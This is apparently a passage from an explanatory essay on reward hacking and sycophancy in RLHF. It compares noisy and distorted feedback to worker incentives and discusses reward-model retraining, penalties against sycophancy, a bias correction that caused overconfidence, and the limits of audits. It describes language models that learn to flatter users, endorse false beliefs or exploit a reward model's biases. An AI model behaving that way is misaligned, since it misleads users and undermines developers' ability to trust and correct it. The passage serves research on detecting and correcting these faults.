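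In the first case, the employer measures only a₁, without error. A bonus of b per unit leads the worker to choose a₁ = b and a₂ = 0. The surplus is b − b²/2, which is at most one half. In the second case, the employer measures a₁ + a₂ with enough noise that a bonus of b creates a risk costing the worker b². The worker chooses a₁ = a₂ = b, and the surplus is 2b − b² − b² = 2b − 2b², which is also at most one half.

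In this example, the two faults are equally harmful, but more precise measurement helps only with the second. The precise measure of a₁ has no noise, so the employer can do better only by measuring a₂ as well.

The comparison with RLHF is imperfect because a language model does not need extra pay for bearing risk. When feedback is noisy, the developer needs more ratings instead. Distortion works similarly in both settings, and so does one remedy. An employer can tie pay less closely to a distorted measure, and a developer can use a smaller β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Both then give up some of the improvement that the measure could have produced.

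### Renewing and auditing the feedback

Oprea and Bâra note that developers increasingly retrain the reward model as the language model changes. If the language model starts to produce long lists because the reward model overvalues them, raters can compare the new answers and the developer can correct the scores. This should work well for the shortcuts that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, since the reward model gave high scores to exaggerated features that people did not prefer. Retraining does not remove a preference that the raters themselves have. If new raters choose flattering answers 60% of the time, the new reward model will also score flattery more highly.

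For that, the developer needs outside information, such as careful ratings from people who have checked the facts. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty is 0.41, the amount that raters' taste had added. The developer must be able to tell which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied.

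Removing one known bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they became overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

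An audit might miss such a change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere. This is true even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because training can lead the model to produce answers unlike those in the set. The auditor has to test answers from the newly trained model and track features such as confidence and flattery as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked.

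After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would make some changes of this kind, including adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers, and blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. The sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it returns, while testers who talk freely with the model are more likely to notice a fault that nobody thought to test for.

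Both kinds of check still require someone to judge the new answers. An auditor can mark trivia questions with an answer key, but there is no key for advice to someone thinking of leaving a job or a marriage. The auditor then has to rely on further human judgements, which may be as unsettled as the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.
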